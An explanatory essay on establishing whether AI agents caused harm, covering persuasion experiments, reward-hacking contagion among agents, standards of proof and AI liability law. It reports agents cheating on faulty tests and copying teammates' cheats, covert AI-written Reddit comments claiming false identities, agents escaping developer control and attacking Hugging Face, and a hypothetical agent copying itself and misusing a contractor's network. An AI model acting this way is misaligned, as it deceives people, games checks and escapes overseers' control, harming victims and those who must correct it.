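The share of pages that AI wrote probably overstates AI's share of what people read. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites but 11.6% of pages from the most central ones. Nearly four-fifths of the growth since 2021 came from sites such as those of small businesses and local clubs, which probably have few readers.

A study of the 2016 US election shows that large totals can be misleading. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 32 million US users could have seen posts from these accounts. The study also matched the Twitter feeds of 1,496 people with surveys they answered before and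 during the campaign.

Just 1% of these people accounted for 70% of the exposure. Strong Republicans, who mostly didn't need persuading to support Donald Trump, had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained four posts a day from the Russian accounts, 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. These figures count posts that appeared in a feed, whether or not anyone read them. Most of the Russian accounts' posts appeared because an ordinary account had shared them, so a record of who followed the Russian accounts would have missed most of the exposure.

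Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. Their central estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points towards. The study could therefore have missed an effect of a few tenths of a point, which would matter in a very close election. They also stress that their data are observational. People who saw many of the posts differed from those who saw few, and comparing each person's views before and after removes only differences that stay constant. The study covers only Twitter and doesn't measure the effect of the public alarm about Russian interference.

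A natural experiment can sometimes provide a fairer comparison. Suppose a fault in the tram forum's mobile app hides all new comments from its users for a month. Support for the tram stays at 55% among app users and falls to 50% among website users. The five-point gap is evidence that the comments changed opinions, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. But the fault hid comments from both people and agents, so the gap measures their combined effect.

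### What experiments show about AI persuasion

Randomised experiments solve the comparison problem by randomly assigning who talks to an AI. The largest so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 people and 19 models. The most persuasive versions moved people's agreement with a political statement by more than ten points on a 100-point scale. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

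A newer set of experiments compared AI with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited champion debaters, professional canvassers and members of the public to argue by text for the same positions as the AI. The size of the effect due to AI depends on what would have happened without it:

| What people would have had instead of the AI | Extra movement in agreement due to AI |
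|---|---|
| A chat on a neutral topic | 13.9 points |
| A conversation with a randomly chosen member of the public | 8.2 points |
| A conversation with an elite debater | 4.6 points |

If the tram's opponents would otherwise have hired skilled campaigners to hold the same conversations, using AI made much less difference than the first row implies. The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. This suggests the advantage came from the amount of information the AI could supply rather than a special skill in manipulation.

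Much of the effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again after five to ten months. An overseer who measured opinion on the day of the conversations would therefore greatly overestimate their effect on a vote ten months later.

A change in belief is not good evidence of a change in behaviour either. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, conversations with the AI raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero.

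Participants in all these studies were paid, and outside a study most people might ignore the AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) therefore separates receiving a message from accepting it. It estimates that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning. It concludes that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat to democracy, because it was hard to get enough people to talk to them.

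### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion among people who did not know they were in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. A user whose view has changed can award the commenter a "delta".

In its abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that 17% of comments earned a delta when the AI saw only the post, and 18% when it also had a profile of the post's author. A version trained on the forum's successful comments earned one 9% of the time. The rate for human comments was just under 3%.

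Because the researchers ran the accounts, there is no doubt about the AI's presence, and a delta shows that the author read the comment. The evidence that AI was more persuasive than people is weaker for several reasons:

- **The human comparison was not random.** Chance decided which version of the AI replied to a post, but not whether the AI or a person did. The AI also skipped posts that required recent knowledge.
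- **Many posts were missing.** The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that were later deleted, leaving 478. Authors who had changed their minds may have been more or less likely to delete.
- **A delta is a public gesture.** It may reflect politeness or a minor concession, and the researchers did not check later whether the person's view had really changed.
- **The forum is unusual.** Its users ask others to change their minds.

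The missing posts probably don't explain the whole gap. If the three groups were about the same size, around 70 of the 478 comments earned a delta. Even if no comments on deleted posts had earned one, the overall rate would have been 6.6%, more than twice the human figure. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, but that count may include several comments in one discussion, so it isn't directly comparable.

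Outsiders can't investigate much further. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them. Two-thirds referred to the reader's identity or claimed an identity for the writer, such as trauma counsellor. But the archive doesn't show which model or version of the experiment produced each comment, so the paper could not connect these tactics to the randomised groups.

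The researchers had not asked users for consent, and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the lead researcher received a warning. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published, according to *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Covert persuasion is therefore hard to test fairly, since telling people about the AI changes what the test measures.

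### Influence or similarity

Agents may also affect people who never see their posts, because readers of the posts repeat the claims to others. This kind of spread is hard to identify from observation alone, because people tend to connect with others like themselves. Friends may repeat the same claim independently because they share a worldview or read the same newspaper.

Suppose half the forum's users dislike public spending and the other half don't. In any given week, 40% of the first group and 2% of the second repeat a claim about the tram's cost, regardless of what anyone else does. Each user follows one person from their own group. Among users who follow somebody who repeated the claim, 38% repeat it too, compared with 16% of the others. This difference arises without any influence between users, because each follows someone from their own group, but it looks like contagion.

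Random seeding can separate influence from similarity. A researcher takes 400 neighbourhood groups, picks 200 at random and shows one member of each a new, harmless message about the tram. If 12% of the other members repeat it in the seeded groups and 7% in the rest, the seeding accounts for the difference of five percentage points, apart from chance variation. Similarity can't explain the difference, because chance decided which groups received the message. The result doesn't show which member influenced which.

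### How cheating spreads among agents

Experimenters can control what AI agents see far more closely than what people see. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for each round it played. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade working around the test, so an agent that passed it had cheated.

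In one experiment, Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' work from the previous round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This comparison is less conclusive than it looks because Vaid chose where to plant the first cheater, but most of the other cheating neighbours emerged during the experiment. If one agent's cheating leads a neighbour to cheat, both then have a cheating neighbour, even though only one influenced the other. Honest neighbours can also encourage cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did when the record was empty. The task also mattered, since only the planted agents cheated on the second of the network experiment's two problems.

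The experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw provide better evidence of influence. In one, the agents saw a record of teammates' work containing either no cheats or one cheat marked "accepted". The last column of the table shows the increase in the cheating rate divided by the higher rate. At least this share of the cheating must have depended on seeing the cheat.

| Model | Cheated after seeing no cheat | Cheated after seeing one accepted cheat | Minimum share due to seeing it |
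|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 71% |

An overseer who catches a GPT-4.1 agent cheating under these conditions can therefore be fairly confident that it wouldn't have cheated without the teammate's example. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the evidence supports little more than an even chance of this, even though it cheated more often. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in a similar test, so one model's rate can't be assumed to apply to another. Every task was a programming problem, and the results don't show how claims spread among people.

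### When only a share or a probability is possible

The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose 10,000 residents talk to an AI that asks them to sign a petition against the tram. About 2,000 would have signed anyway, and the conversations raise the total to 3,970. The AI caused 1,970 of the signatures, about half, but as with the founders who lost their loans, nobody can tell which ones.

An overseer can sometimes be more confident that agents caused a collective outcome than that they caused any of the individual choices behind it. Suppose the tram goes to a referendum, and its opponents win by 1,000 votes. If agents brought out 3,000 opponents who would otherwise have stayed at home, they decided the result, even if nobody can identify any of those voters. In practice the 3,000 would be an estimate. If its standard error were 1,750 votes, the overseer could attribute the result to the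 agents with only about 87% confidence, which is the probability that the true number exceeded 1,000.

For a slow change such as a decline in trust in the news, researchers may not be able to estimate even the share caused by AI. The change has no clear starting date, and once AI text appears on a quarter of web pages, it is hard to find a group of people who have never read any. Researchers could still randomly reduce some people's exposure and measure the effect on their trust. That would show the effect of reducing exposure now, but not how much of the past decline was due to AI.

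## What courts and regulators accept as proof of cause

An overseer who is 87% confident that agents decided the tram referendum has enough evidence to win most civil cases, but probably not enough to convict anyone of a crime. The law requires more certainty for some decisions than for others, mainly because some mistakes do more damage.

In English and American civil courts, a claimant usually has to show that a fact is more likely than not, or more than 50% probable. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges decline to put a number on this, though scholars often use 90% or 95% as an illustration. An official usually needs only grounds for suspicion to open an investigation.

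The same evidence can meet different standards of proof depending on the claim, as with the security firm's findings in the earlier cyberattack example. Each probability in the table is the chance that the claim and all those above it are true.

| Claim | Probability | Enough to investigate? | More likely than not? | Beyond reasonable doubt (taken as 95%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The servers took part | 98% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
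| The group also ran them | 83% | Yes | Yes | No |
| A government also gave the order | 58% | Yes | Yes, narrowly | No |

Civil courts usually apply the standard to each element of a claim separately, which can favour a claimant with a long causal chain. Suppose the battery maker's founder shows that the defendant's agent wrote the false report, that traders sold because of it, and that their selling led the bank to call in the loan, each with 70% probability. Each element meets the standard, but if the three are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.7³, or 34%.

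Statistics about groups can have the opposite problem. In the earlier example of thirty founders who lost their loans after false reports, at least two-thirds lost them because of a report. The probability that a report caused any given founder's loss is therefore above 50%, but courts are often reluctant to find a defendant liable on such a figure alone. Doing so would make the defendant pay all thirty, including up to ten it had not harmed.

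### When a suspicion is enough

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for reporting. It defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, such as a death or serious damage to property. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report the incident once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death, where suspecting a causal link is enough, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can file an incomplete report first and add to it later.

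Suppose a hospital's triage agent ranks a patient as non-urgent, a nurse accepts the ranking, and the patient dies. The provider thinks there is a 30% chance that a correct ranking would have saved the patient. It should report the death, even though the family could not win a civil case on that figure. The nurse's decision does not remove the duty, because the Act covers indirect causes. (Few such reports are likely until the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect.)

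### Europe's presumptions of defect and cause

A person harmed by an agent rarely has the records needed to prove how the harm happened. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), addresses this problem for defective products, which now include software. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *Radical changes to Europe's product liability rules adopted*. Member states must write it into national law by that date.

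The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. They don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A claimant with a plausible case can also ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in some situations the court must presume what the claimant can't prove.

Chambers' *Defective by design* lists three situations in which courts presume a defect: the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the type of harm the claimant suffered, or the product obviously malfunctions in normal use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, courts also presume the causal link. *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, a chart of the rules, adds that for technically complex products,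 if proof is unduly difficult, the claimant may need to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 European ruling that a pacemaker could count as defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the particular device was faulty. By analogy, a claimant might use the failure rate of other agents running the same software to show that an agent was defective, though this would not prove that the defect caused the particular harm.

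Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for losses such as injury, damaged private property or destroyed personal data. The battery maker's founder lost money on a loan, and Hugging Face is a company, so neither could claim. An agent that escapes from an internal test may also fall outside the directive, because its developer never put it on the market.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered some of these gaps. According to a draft text from the Council of the European Union, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims, and created a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement, so fault-based claims still depend on each country's law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports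 renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents with agents, including some during testing.

### How a presumption works when logs are missing

Suppose a householder's AI agent is meant to close a water valve when a sensor detects a leak. Her flat floods while she is away, ruining €20,000 worth of furniture. Either the agent never sent the command, or it did and the valve, made by another company, jammed. Based on known failure rates, there is a 40% probability that the agent failed. Only the agent's log, which is stored on its provider's servers, could show which happened.

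The directive leaves the standard of proof to national law, and some countries require a probability far above 50%. In Germany, for example, the judge must be convinced beyond practical doubt. The table uses 90% for this standard.

| What happens to the log | What follows | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| The provider discloses it, and it shows no command | The householder can prove the defect directly | The householder |
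| The provider discloses it, and it shows a command | The valve is to blame | The provider |
| The provider has it but ignores the court's order | The court presumes a defect, and a flood is typical of that defect. The provider must prove that the agent worked, but has only a 60% case | The householder |
| The provider deleted it before the dispute | There is nothing left to disclose. The householder must show that a defect is at least likely, but has only a 40% case | Probably the provider |

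The presumption matters so much here because neither side can reach 90%, and whoever has the burden of proof therefore loses. This holds for any probability between 10% and 90%. In a court that required only a probability above 50%, the provider could try to rebut the presumption with its 60% case, though the judge might infer from its refusal to produce the log that the log was damaging.

The last two rows show a bad incentive, since a provider that deletes its logs early may do better than one that keeps but hides them. National rules against destroying evidence would help if the provider expected a lawsuit when it deleted the logs. A legal duty to keep logs would help more, but the AI Act's logging duties probably wouldn't cover a household agent like this one.

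### Dividing the loss by market share

Sometimes a claimant can prove what kind of product caused the harm but not who made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman said she had developed tumours because her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. Around 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't identify which one made her mother's pills. California's Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

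Suppose four providers sell nearly identical agents, with market shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and one of these agents causes a loss of $100,000. A victim who sues the two largest providers would recover $40,000 from the first and $30,000 from the second. A provider may pay for harm it didn't cause in any one case, but over many cases each pays roughly for the harm its own agents caused.

Market-share liability works only if the products are equally dangerous. If two providers have equal market shares but one's agents cause harm three times as often, that provider causes 75% of the harm and pays for 50%. Makers of the drug DES used the same formula, whereas agents differ in their models, tools and instructions. Courts have mostly refused to extend the rule beyond interchangeable products, so it would fit copies of one open model better than competing commercial agents.

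### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". A company therefore can't argue that its agent's independent decision ended the company's own responsibility.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It doesn't make defendants automatically liable, and they can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of others. For example, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI blamed the boy's misuse of the platform for his actions. That argument concerns a person's conduct, so the statute doesn't rule it out.

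The plaintiff must still prove causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that, in negligence cases, California courts ask whether the defendant was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. If two operators' agents flood a server together, this test can cover both operators even though neither agent passes the but-for test. The harder disputes may be about foreseeability, since a company that can't argue that the agent acted by itself may argue instead that nobody could have predicted what it did.

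### What California must prove against OpenAI

Foreseeability is central to the case that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It is not seeking damages for Hugging Face.

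The state relies on two legal theories that require different proof. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that OpenAI's safety statements were fraudulent, the state must prove that they were likely to deceive the public, but it does not have to prove that they caused the intrusion.

To prove its public nuisance claim, the state must connect OpenAI's conduct to a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. In an earlier California case about lead paint, an appeals court relied on the companies' knowledge of the hazard they had helped create. The state will therefore probably have to show what OpenAI knew about the danger before the attack began on 9 July, but it probably won't have to show that OpenAI expected an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

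The warnings OpenAI received in May, June and early July are the most useful evidence of foreseeability. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That total is weaker evidence unless the state can show how many of these incidents came before the attack and who at OpenAI knew about them.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This doesn't help OpenAI on foreseeability unless the labs identified the challenge only after July, though it may be a reasonable complaint about fairness.

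Four advocacy groups are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same competition law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property as a result of the practice. Both cases are at an early stage, and the allegations remain unproven.

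### Proposed federal liability

No federal statute specifically makes developers liable for what their agents do. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other serious frontier AI bills. Congress had passed none of the three as of 4 December. Liability for unintended actions would matter most in a case like Hugging Face's, where the developer did not intend to attack anyone, but a victim would still have to show whose model had acted.

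### Strict liability, fault and the responsibility gap

Supporters of strict liability want developers or operators, however careful, to pay for the harm their agents cause. Courts would then not need to find the decisive step in a log or decide which precautions were reasonable. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability for especially dangerous AI activities, and his *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) calls for three changes to the law.

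Suppose a provider could prevent $1 million of expected harm by spending $400,000 on safeguards. Under a fault rule, victims might prove carelessness in only 30% of cases. The provider would then expect to pay $300,000 without the safeguards, so skipping them would be cheaper. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay the full $1 million, so the safeguards would be worth buying.

That result assumes that victims can show whose agent harmed them. If they could show this only 30% of the time, the provider would again expect to pay $300,000. Strict liability therefore reduces the need to trace harm in detail within a company's systems, but victims must still identify the company.

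Defenders of fault-based liability object that strict liability would make careful companies pay for harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, including harm from criminals who misuse their agents. Companies might withdraw useful products, and small developers might be unable to get insurance. Supporters of strict liability can reply that someone has to bear the loss, and that the developer is usually better placed than the victim to reduce the risk or insure against it, though this is less true for developers of open models, who can't monitor or update every copy. Some plaintiffs rely on both approaches. Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

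A more radical view is that nobody is responsible for some of the harm that AI causes. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued this about learning machines in 2004. In his view, people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and the makers and users of a learning machine can't fully foresee or control what it does. So they can't fairly be held responsible for all of it, and neither can the machine.

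One reply is that somebody controls the decision to deploy an unpredictable agent, and that person can foresee that harm of that general kind is possible, even if they can't foresee the particular harm. Another is that compensation doesn't require blame, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. These replies seem sufficient for civil liability. They are less convincing for criminal punishment, where it would be wrong to convict someone merely because nobody else was available.

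Some apparent gaps in liability are due to missing evidence. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who lets an AI agent improve the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and works with several other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI finds that the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the change. Somebody may well have been careless, but no court could tell who without better records.

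### Getting the logs in time

A victim who doesn't know who ran an agent can sometimes sue an unnamed defendant in a US court and ask the judge to let them subpoena the provider for the name. The process usually takes weeks or months. A public authority can often demand records before suing, but it may still struggle to get them. California served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September 2026. In its complaint 47 days later, the state said it had received mostly public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

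Criminal investigators have stronger powers. In the US, they can require communications and cloud providers to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a warrant or other order. The 2018 CLOUD Act extends US orders to data these providers store abroad. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation applies only to criminal cases, and it is not yet settled how far it covers companies that host AI models.

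Where no such arrangement exists, investigators have to ask the other country's government for help, which often takes many months. A provider that keeps logs for only six months might delete them before the request arrives, so investigators should first ask the provider to preserve them.

A civil claimant in Europe can ask a US court to order a provider there to produce evidence, but the judge may refuse. Under the new EU directive, if a manufacturer outside the EU ignores a European court's disclosure order, the court can presume that its product was defective without seeing the log. The directive also allows the claimant to sue the product's EU importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, which makes it easier to collect any damages.
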